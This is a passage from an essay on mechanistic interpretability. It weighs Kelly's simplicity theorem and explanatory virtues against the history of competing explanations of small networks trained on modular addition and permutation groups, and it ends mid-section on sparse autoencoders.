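The closest case is the study of causal diagrams, in which arrows between variables show what influences what. The effects are statistical dependencies between the variables, so a diagram with fewer arrows is simpler. In *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) prove a result about methods that only observe the variables. In two standard families of models, any such method that converges to the truth may have to conclude that X causes Y, then that Y causes X, and so on, as further variables turn out to be connected. This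 can happen any number of times, however strong the evidence looked at each stage. They argue that the best methods reverse their conclusions no more than necessary.

They also ran four published methods on simulated data from a network in which X causes Y. Two of them, CPC and GES, favour diagrams with fewer arrows and made about two reversals, close to the minimum. The other two, PC and FCI, made one more. At around 10,000 observations, PC returned the answer that X causes Y in about a third of trials, although the opposite direction also fitted the data and was equally simple. That answer was correct, but PC stopped returning it as the sample grew.

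Interpretability researchers are in a better position than people who can only observe, because they can intervene on any part of a network. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that if a large enough experiment misses an effect, the effect is probably too small to matter in practice. Without experiments, researchers can turn out to be wrong about the direction of even a strong causal link.

### Three attention heads

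Attention heads are components of a language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. Suppose an investigator wants to know which of three heads, A, B and C, help a model complete sentences with the right name. They ablate the heads and measure the change in the output, using more and more sentences to detect smaller changes. Each detected change is an effect and adds a head to the explanation. There are eight possible answers, ranging from none of the heads, if other parts of the model are responsible, to all three.

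Starting with "all three" has the same drawback as starting with "cubic", though it may look like the cautious choice because it leaves nothing out. If the effects are slow to appear, the investigator must switch to "none" and then add the heads back one at a time. This takes four reversals, compared with three when starting with "none".

| Heads that matter | Worst case, adding heads as effects appear | Worst case, starting with all three |
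|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 3 |
| Three | 3 | 4 |

Now suppose the investigator knows that at least one of the heads matters. "Only A", "only B" and "only C" are then equally simple, so Kelly's rule is to suspend judgement until an effect appears. An investigator who guesses "only A" makes a needless reversal if the head turns out to be B. PC made the same kind of mistake when it picked a direction for the arrow too early.

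An investigator could avoid reversals by saying only that A matters and taking no view on B and C. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between a razor of silence, which recommends agnosticism about causes we don't need, and a razor of denial, which holds that those causes do not exist. Claims about circuits usually involve denial. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when researchers replace the activations outside it. Saying that A is the whole circuit therefore implies that the model can perform the behaviour without B and C, and later evidence can overturn that claim.

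### Checking the conditions

The example meets the theorem's conditions by construction. Each set of heads implies its own set of effects, and every path can continue to "all three", so there are no short paths. Real networks fit these conditions less well.

The theorem assumes that an effect, once found, does not later disappear. Suppose head B adds 5 to a running total on every input, and a later layer subtracts 5. If we ablate B by setting its activation to zero, the output is wrong by 5. If we instead replace the activation with its average over many inputs, which is also 5, nothing changes. A researcher who switches from zeros to averages will therefore see B's effect vanish and have to remove B from the explanation. We can avoid this by specifying the intervention in the question, as in "which heads change the output when we set them to zero on these sentences?" The effects then last,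 but we learn less about how the network normally works.

**Removing components one at a time can miss their effects.** If A and B can each do the job alone, ablating either one changes nothing, and only removing both shows that they matter. The number of combinations to test grows from seven for three heads to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Circuit Condensation* points out that proving no smaller circuit would be enough means testing every subset, and that circuits from real models are often too large for this.

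This also limits where the theorem is useful. With three heads and the 12,769 sums of the modulo-113 task, a researcher can test every subset of heads on every input in about 102,000 runs, and can suspend judgement until the runs finish. Kelly's argument matters only when effects can stay hidden indefinitely, so it matters most for large networks, where its other conditions are harder to check.

**The argument requires different theories to predict different effects.** Removing heads meets this requirement for theories about which heads matter, but not for theories about how they work. For example, head A might pass its result to head B, which produces the answer, or A and B might each contribute half of the answer separately. Removing either head ruins the output in both cases. Blocking only the connection from A to B would distinguish the two accounts, because it does damage only in the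 first. If no available intervention distinguishes two accounts, researchers can treat them as one theory. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson do this with causal diagrams, where "X and Y are linked, direction unknown" is an acceptable answer.

The theorem applies even when the network is not simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether evidence can single out one explanation of a network, lists two key assumptions of mechanistic interpretability: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. If both are false, an investigator who starts with a simple explanation will make many reversals, but one who starts with a complicated explanation could have to make even more.

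### Choosing the parts to count

The network's design defines its attention heads, so researchers agree on what counts as one head. Features are often directions, and researchers have to choose which ones to use. For example, we can describe the activations of two units by their individual values, u and v, or by their sum, s = u + v, and their difference, d = u − v. Whether an explanation is simple depends on which pair we use.

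| Explanation | Parts that matter, counting u and v | Parts that matter, counting s and d |
|---|---|---|
| The output is u | 1 | 2 |
| The output is u + v | 2 | 1 |

The ranking reverses because u is half of s plus half of d, while u + v is just s.

Kelly replies to the grue problem that relabelling does not affect simplicity, but this holds only when the question is fixed. "Which units matter?" and "which directions matter?" are different questions that require different experiments, because ablating the direction d changes both units at once. Anyone who counts features therefore has to justify their choice of directions before appealing to the theorem.

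Scoring circuits by size is not enough to give a tool Kelly's guarantee. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) proves that a suitable order of preference among explanations lets a learner eventually stop making prediction errors whenever any method could. It also notes that this order need not correspond to simplicity or minimise revisions.

### Explanatory virtues

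Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a different case for simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations* they combine standards for judging explanations from Bayesian statistics, David Deutsch, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and a tradition that explains events by general laws. They call a standard a virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and a value if scientists happen to prize it.

Accuracy is one of the virtues, and so is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one by one:

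CoEx(E) = log [P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].

Suppose an explanation gives each of two outputs a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always agree. A particular matching pair then has a probability of 1/2, instead of the 1/4 it would have if the outputs were independent, so the co-explanation is one bit.

They rank three virtues highest: simplicity, success in predicting new data (which they call fruitfulness), and being hard to vary. The full trace of a network's calculations is accurate, precise, consistent and testable but still a bad explanation, so those four virtues can't be sufficient. The trace lacks the three they rank highest, but it also fails to unify different observations or appeal to general laws, so the example alone doesn't explain why those three should come first.

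Conspiracy theories help explain why simplicity ranks above unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's observation that such theories connect many facts, including odd ones that the official account leaves out. But these theories are usually bad explanations, because they need one complication after another to deal with contrary evidence.

A successful new prediction supports an explanation because nobody could have adjusted the explanation to fit data that had not been collected. For example, general relativity predicted how much the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Correctly predicting the result of an ablation that nobody has tried would support a circuit explanation in the same way.

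Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an example from Deutsch to show what makes an explanation hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld. The myth is testable, and false, because winter comes to Athens and Australia at different times of year. But we could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. The real explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is hard to vary because every detail contributes to the predictions.

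The formal version requires an explanation E to be at a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), meaning that inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping a few symbols would not raise this score.

We can apply this to the three heads by measuring both terms in bits. In a model with 128 heads, naming one more head takes 7 bits. Suppose including C improves the log accuracy by an average of 0.02 bits per observed output. The gain is 2 bits after 100 outputs, so adding C lowers the score, but 20 bits after 1,000 outputs, so adding C raises it. The break-even point is 350 outputs. As with Kelly's rule, small effects enter the explanation late, but here the reason is that the total gain in accuracy must first exceed the added length.

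The formula has two weaknesses. First, replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged, so the myth could still be at a local maximum unless we require every small edit to lower the score. Second, a local maximum can be a poor explanation overall. If heads A and B are backups for each other, naming only one may improve no predictions while naming both improves many, so an investigator who adds one head at a time would never find the better explanation.

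### Whether simplicity indicates truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that, other things being equal, an explanation with these virtues is more likely to be true. They rely on philosophers such as Samuel Schindler and Richard Swinburne for the general argument. Kelly denies that simpler theories are more likely to be true, arguing that a preference for simple theories stays the same whatever the truth is. The disagreement matters because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to know which of two explanations to believe, whereas Kelly's theorem is only about which one to adopt on the way to the truth.

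The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes a position closer to Kelly's. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) describes him as classing simplicity and unification as pragmatic virtues, which are reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. Zukerman extends this classification to other virtues and counts predicting new data as epistemic, meaning that it bears on whether a theory is true. This seems right, because a successful new prediction is evidence for an explanation even if the truth is complicated. Of the three favoured virtues, it is therefore the most likely to indicate truth.

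Neural networks may still be a special case. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues that networks favour simple functions. If this is right, researchers have some reason, before looking inside a network, to expect its behaviour to be simple. Kelly's argument doesn't rely on this kind of information about the subject matter. But a bias towards simple functions would support simple accounts of behaviour more than simple accounts of mechanism, since a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

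### When a simple account stops the search

An investigator who settles on "only A" and stops testing will never make another reversal, even if B and C matter. Counting reversals therefore cannot distinguish a correct explanation from an abandoned investigation. Kelly discusses a related case, in which someone counting particles falls asleep, misses one, and so avoids a reversal that an alert colleague has to make. His answer is to judge efficiency only from the present onwards. This stops people from using past luck to excuse later inefficiency, but it doesn't make them keep testing. The theorem assumes that investigators will eventually respond to the evidence.

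In interpretability, much of the evidence appears only if someone designs an experiment to find it. A researcher who believes that only A matters has little reason to test B on unusual sentences, but starting with all three gives a reason to test each. A complicated first guess could therefore lead to the truth sooner, even if it requires an extra reversal. Settling too early is a real danger, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies in which plausible explanations of networks proved misleading, one of them about simplified models.

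The best response is probably to keep the simple explanation but report how hard anyone has tried to refute it. From "Only A, after 500 sentences and no joint ablations", other researchers can see what to test next. Some people consider reversals a healthy sign of progress, and Kelly agrees only when the reversals are necessary.

### Simple for whom, and for what purpose

Simplicity also depends on the concepts a reader already has. Suppose a feature is active for the years 1904, 1996 and 2024 but not for the years next to them. It may represent multiples of four or leap years, which exclude century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900. Both descriptions fit the same years from 1901 to 2099. A reader who knows what a leap year is can state either one in two or three words, but a reader who doesn't would need to spell out the exceptions and would find "multiples of four" much simpler.

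Running the model once on the year 1900 would distinguish the two accounts, and under Kelly's rule they are tied until someone does. When a test is this easy, researchers should run it before arguing about which explanation is simpler.

Sober moved away from a single measure of simplicity. According to a review of his book *Ockham's Razors*, he held in 1975 that a simpler theory is one that needs less additional information to answer the questions of interest, which made simplicity depend on the question. In 1988 he also rejected the idea that simplicity means the same thing, and is always a virtue, in every scientific problem.

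The purpose of an explanation matters too. Williams and colleagues hold that no single level is the real one, and they extend this view to the choice of parts. One way of dividing up a network may be best for controlling its outputs, another for understanding how it generalises and a third for detecting deception. Sparse autoencoders with different settings divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, and on this view that is not necessarily a problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals, although they doubt that an explanation can be good without the three virtues they favour.

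Suppose that removing A lowers the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points, removing B by 4, and removing C by 0.2. An investigator who decided in advance to ignore effects below 10 points can still answer "only A" after discovering B and C, because the question was only about large effects. But the 0.2-point drop could mean that, without C, the model fails completely on one sentence in 500, which matters to anyone who has to guarantee its behaviour on that sentence.

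## Rival explanations of small networks trained on group arithmetic

Since 2023 several research groups have published explanations of networks trained on modular addition and similar tasks, which are small enough that a network can be checked on every input. The groups often disagreed about the same kind of network, so their papers are probably the best record in interpretability of how researchers adopt and then revise explanations.

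### The task

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which one element changes nothing (here 0) and every element has an element that undoes it. After modular addition, researchers moved on to permutations, the ways of reordering a row of items. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order usually matters. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S5, whose table of combinations has 14,400 entries.

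Researchers often train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on 30% of the sums. The network soon got all of those right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest as well. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and it made people curious about what the network was doing once it no longer relied on memory.

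Running every sum settles how accurate such a network is, so the disagreements are about its intermediate steps.

### Adding angles

To add 10 and 3 on a clock face, we can turn the hand by 300 degrees and then by another 90. The total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the hand points to 1. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), adds in this way. It places each number on a circle, combines the two angles, and gives each candidate answer c the score

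cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

With 113 numbers in order around one circle, w is about 3.2 degrees, and a candidate off by one scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles with different spacings, or frequencies. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer off by one scores about −2.

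The evidence was unusually good. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values slightly improved the predictions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance. They could also explain grokking. The circles form gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised part.

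The middle step was harder to pin down. Adding angles this way requires multiplication, because

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

A unit that adds its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero cannot multiply them directly. Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to the attention heads and the layer of units after them, working together.

### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention heads that always gave both inputs equal weight, so attention couldn't do any of the multiplication. They found a different method, which they called the pizza, and they called the original method the clock.

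The pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the halfway points of 0 and 1, of 5 and 8, and of 10 and 3 all lie on one line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 1. Every total has its own line, so the network can read the answer from the thin slice that contains the halfway point. This requires absolute values but no multiplication. Units that replace negatives with zero can easily compute absolute values, as the two-unit distance network does for |x − y|.

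The pizza's score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the halfway point from the centre. On the 12-hour clock face, where w is 30 degrees, the two formulas give these scores:

| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: off by one | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
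| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza fails on 1 + 7 because those numbers are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing circles from a trained network. It got 33% of sums right with one circle left, 91% with three, and 100% with all six.

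In the same network, with only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. In an ordinary network with working attention, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b, as the clock formula implies. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention from none to full, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention.

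Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those unexplained.

This undermined universality, the idea that every network learns the same method for the same task. It did not change the explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed.

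### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had meanwhile extended the clock to other groups. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Every finite group similarly has matrices that multiply the way its elements combine. A set of such matrices, one for each element, is a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations.

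For S5, the most obvious representation uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that record where each item goes. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, which here counts the items that stay in place. The score of a candidate z for "y, then x" is the trace of the product of the matrices for x, y and the reverse of z. If z is right, its reverse undoes the other two, so all five items stay in place and the trace is 5. If z is wrong, the trace is at most 3, because a permutation can't leave exactly four of five items in place. The clock is a special case of scoring by trace, since the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ.

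Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's weights came from one irreducible representation, and proposed that the network multiplies matrices and then takes the trace.

A year later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same task and architecture. They noticed that neurons respond to particular sets of permutations, such as the 24 that move item 3 to place 1. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to its set. Otherwise the neuron can become active and raise the scores of permutations outside the set. With enough neurons responding to different sets, a single permutation ends up with the highest score.

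The two accounts looked like rivals. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with interventions on the network, but these were weak evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction, so choosing between the accounts required a stricter test.

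### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. They turn the explanation into a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

The percentage must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so the verifier assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an idealised network, built from the explanation, always scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other. If the verifier can show that this gap is never more than 2 points smaller in the real network, the real network is always right. If the gap might be 6 points smaller, the verifier guarantees nothing. A bad explanation therefore produces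 a percentage that is low but still valid.

A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy while requiring little computation from the verifier. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but requires a lot of computation. A program that always returns 0% requires almost none, but its guarantee is usually far below the true accuracy. This is the trade-off between accuracy and length again, with length measured by computation.

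Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The networks attend to large numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much as 40.

They wrote 102 verifiers that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

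| Verifier | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check groups of up to three different numbers | About 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | About 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second verifier uses roughly four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It relies on a proof that, for this architecture, a network that handles certain simpler sequences correctly must also handle their mixtures correctly. The third verifier uses 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

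The losses come mainly from assuming the worst case for each of several parts separately. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 63. Together they have no effect, but a verifier that considers them separately must allow for a change of −63. Small errors in several matrices add up in the same way, and Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound on the error could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They also found some evidence that better explanations help. Among verifiers that used about the same amount of computation, those whose simplification fitted a network more closely tended to give it a better guarantee.

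### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues applied this test to S5 and could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the units multiply matrices. The coset account was also incomplete, because many sets of weights make a neuron's inputs cancel at the right times, but most of those sets would not produce a working network.

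Wu and colleagues looked for the missing details and found that the matrices reorder a small set of vectors. For S5, the smallest set has five evenly spaced vectors. The network assigns a number to each vector and compares these numbers in pairs.

For example, with three places, suppose y swaps the items in places 1 and 2, and x then swaps the items in places 2 and 3. The item that starts in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3. The full answer is 1→3, 2→1, 3→2.

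The network gives each place an item can occupy after permutation y and before permutation x an arbitrary number, say 0, 1 and 3 for places 1, 2 and 3. It has nine neurons, one for each possible move. For the 1→2 neuron, y takes an item from place 1 to place 2, which has the number 1, while x brings an item to place 2 from place 3, which has the number 3, so the activation is 3 − 1 = 2. For the 1→3 neuron, y takes an item from place 1 to place 2 and x takes it from place 2 to place 3, so the activation is 1 − 1 = 0. Negative results become zero.

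Only three neurons are active: 1→2 at 2, 2→2 at 3, and 2→3 at 1. Each lowers the score of every candidate that includes its move.

| Candidate | Reduction in score |
|---|---|
| 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 (right) | 0 |
| 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 | 1 |
| 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 | 2 |
| 1→1, 2→2, 3→3 | 3 |
| 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 3 |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 3 |

The right answer always gets the highest score. For any candidate, the differences for its three moves add up to zero before the negatives are removed. All three are zero only for the right answer, so every other candidate has at least one positive difference, which lowers its score.

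Both earlier observations follow from this. The neuron for 1→3 stays at zero whenever the combined permutation makes that move, which is the coset pattern. The vectors belong to a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights fit their pattern if and only if the weights have both earlier properties. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together.

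The new account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons for a complete set of comparisons, while the other needs 100.

Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on S5 and ran three verifiers on each.

| Verifier | Average time | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
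| Try every input | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
| Coset account | Not reported here | 0% for every network |
| New account | 0.75 seconds | 95% or more for 45% of networks; 50.4% on average |

The new verifier is about three times as fast because the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so one run is enough to check it. The verifier then only has to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal.

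The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the other half, which produced the average of 50.4%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that the argument above did not hold for many of them, either because different neurons used different numbers for the same vector or because some of the pairs were missing. The new explanation was false for those networks, although they had both of the properties that the earlier researchers reported.

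The coset verifier's failure is harder to interpret. Somebody has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues admit that their program may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary. A guarantee of 0% is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high guarantee is strong evidence for one.

### One method after all?

By 2024, small networks seemed to learn at least two methods for modular addition and another for composing permutations. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that all of these methods follow one template.

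The template comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. There is only one answer in this range because 91 is 7 × 13.

McCracken and colleagues first thought that networks use the theorem exactly when the modulus has suitable factors. Early results supported this, since the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds looked the same. Networks also perform just as well with prime moduli such as 59 and 113, which have no suitable factors.

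They therefore loosened the idea. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a run of numbers that are close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. Each approximate coset narrows down the answer without fixing an exact remainder, and several circles with different spacings together narrow it down to one number. Clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all do this, although they compute it differently.

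The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in roughly this way across moduli of very different sizes.

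Networks with one hidden layer are an exception if they receive each number as a separate input, without a learned position for it. These networks use every available frequency. Adding a layer or learned positions reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

This loose template describes what the networks have in common but not how any one of them works, so it is less informative than the accounts it covers. Someone who knows only that a network combines approximate cosets could not write down its intermediate values or build the kind of verifier that Wu and colleagues used.

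Several of the same researchers then reopened the lower-level question. In a clock, attention adds the angles, so the results should lie on a circle, whereas in a pizza the halfway points fill a disc. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of each frequency and plotted their values just before negative values are set to zero. Pizza networks gave a disc, as expected, but so did clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both cases, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The pattern held statistically across hundreds of networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

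The clock and pizza formulas both contain cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circles, the key frequencies and the ablation results still stand. The claim that attention adds the angles before the units act has to be dropped. Zhong and colleagues also measured a clear difference between the two kinds of network in how their final scores depend on a − b.

### Evidence from 2026

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons combine and why training produces them. It studies networks with one hidden layer and no attention, mostly on addition modulo 23. Each neuron has one frequency and gives a noisy score, but the noise largely cancels when the neurons' frequencies and starting angles are varied enough.

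Two false peaks remain, one at twice each input. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, and up to an overall scale, their formula gives the right answer, 8, a score of 10.5. It gives 6 and 10 a score of 4.75 each, and every other answer −1. The network is right because the true peak is the highest, and training scales up all the scores until the gap is decisive. The false peaks come from the weakness that Zhong and colleagues identified in the pizza algorithm.

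He and colleagues also changed what the units in a trained network do to their inputs. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the units took absolute values or squares instead of replacing negatives with zero. It fell to about 4%, which is chance, when the units passed their inputs through unchanged. So the network's method depends on a general property of the units, not on the exact operation used in training.

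Which frequency a neuron ends up with depends largely on chance. Each neuron starts with random amounts of every frequency, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows fastest. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the frequencies to the training data, where the statistics of modular addition make each frequency develop almost independently of the others.

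A second paper by He's group, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), extends the analysis to every finite group. It proves that, with probability one, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. This confirms what Chughtai and colleagues saw in individual neurons, at least for networks that have squaring units and train on the complete table, but it doesn't confirm that the network as a whole multiplies matrices. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) gives a related analysis for longer sequences of elements. Predicting which representations a particular network will learn is harder because the selection varies from one random start to the next, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as an open problem.

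The clearest reversal of 2026 concerns multiplication modulo 113. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) had reported that networks use a few key frequencies for addition but seem to use all frequencies for multiplication. Multiplication and the networks' solution to it therefore looked messier than their addition counterparts.

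Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the mess came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. Ordering them by discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. A number's discrete logarithm is its exponent in this list, so 1 has logarithm 0, 2 has logarithm 2 and 4 has logarithm 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their logarithms to get 6, which counts as 0 because the powers repeat every six steps. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

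Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out and 496 of the 512 neurons had a single clear frequency. In the usual order, no frequency stood out and no neuron had a single clear one. The network was using the same method that networks use for modular addition.

This evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without ablations, and the pattern appeared in only about 80% of random starts. But relabelling the numbers would be very unlikely to produce such order if the network weren't using the labels.

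### Reversals, refinements and changes of level

Some of these changes only add detail, and one moves to a different level of description. These are not reversals in Kelly's sense, which means giving up an adopted explanation.

| Change | What researchers gave up | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Clock only, to clock and pizza | The idea that all such networks add angles | Reversal of the general claim only |
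| Matrix multiplication to cosets | Matrix multiplication as the method for permutations | Reversal |
| Matrices and cosets to reordered vectors | The idea that either earlier account was complete | Refinement |
| Exact to approximate remainders | The need for a modulus with factors | Reversal, within one team |
| Clock and pizza to approximate remainders | Nothing about individual networks | More abstract level |
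| Clock and pizza to a disc in both | Angle addition by attention | Reversal of one step |
| All frequencies to four, in multiplication | The idea that multiplication needs a messier method | Reversal |

Some entries are debatable. For example, one could call the second row a mistake about what the evidence ruled out, because the coset findings did not conflict with what Chughtai and colleagues had observed in single neurons.

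Only the last row starts from a complicated account, and nobody had chosen that account over a simpler one that fitted. Nobody could see the simple account until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. The complicated one came from the choice of which parts to count.

The other reversals also began with elegant accounts. The clock and the matrix method are short, rest on well-known mathematics and turned out to be right about many things. Both were vague about how simple units multiply, and it was natural to assume the step that the mathematics suggested. Researchers then extended the accounts to networks whose internals they had not examined.

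This doesn't refute the case for trying the simplest explanation first. Kelly's theorem allows reversals that new evidence forces, and nobody knows how many there would have been if researchers had started with complicated accounts. But the theorem deals with evidence that may take arbitrarily long to appear, and most of the evidence here was in the weights from the beginning. The network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used to argue against the clock had been public since the clock and pizza work. A better lesson is to treat an account with an unexplained step as unfinished, however elegant it is. Verifiers help because a missing step produces a low guarantee, which is how Wu and colleagues discovered they didn't understand half of their own networks.

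### From complete checks to large models

Researchers can compare an explanation of these small networks with every output and every intermediate value, across networks trained from hundreds of random starts. They can also report what share of the networks it fits, which is rare elsewhere in interpretability.

None of this carries over easily to large models. Trying every input for S5 takes only 2.2 seconds, so a proof that takes 0.75 seconds isn't needed. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, so a proof that avoids trying them all would be essential. But worst-case errors grow as they pass through more parts, and large models have many more parts than a one-layer transformer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

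Researchers also knew what to look for in networks trained on group arithmetic, because mathematicians had worked out the theory of frequencies, representations and cosets long before. Even so, researchers took three years to agree on roughly how the networks do addition. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a good summary or a convincing argument.

Even for addition, findings from small networks may not carry over to large ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, reuses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays instead of a separate circle for each.

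## How many features a network has, and whether the shortest description decides

Unlike with modular addition, researchers have no ready-made list of features for a language model, so they train sparse autoencoders to propose one. The length of the list depends on how they set up the autoencoder. If a network has a definite number of features, researchers need a way to tell which list is right. An obvious candidate is to choose the list that gives the shortest overall description.

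### How a sparse autoencoder works

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token at each layer by 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder encodes these numbers with a dictionary, often of tens of thousands of entries, and then decodes them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

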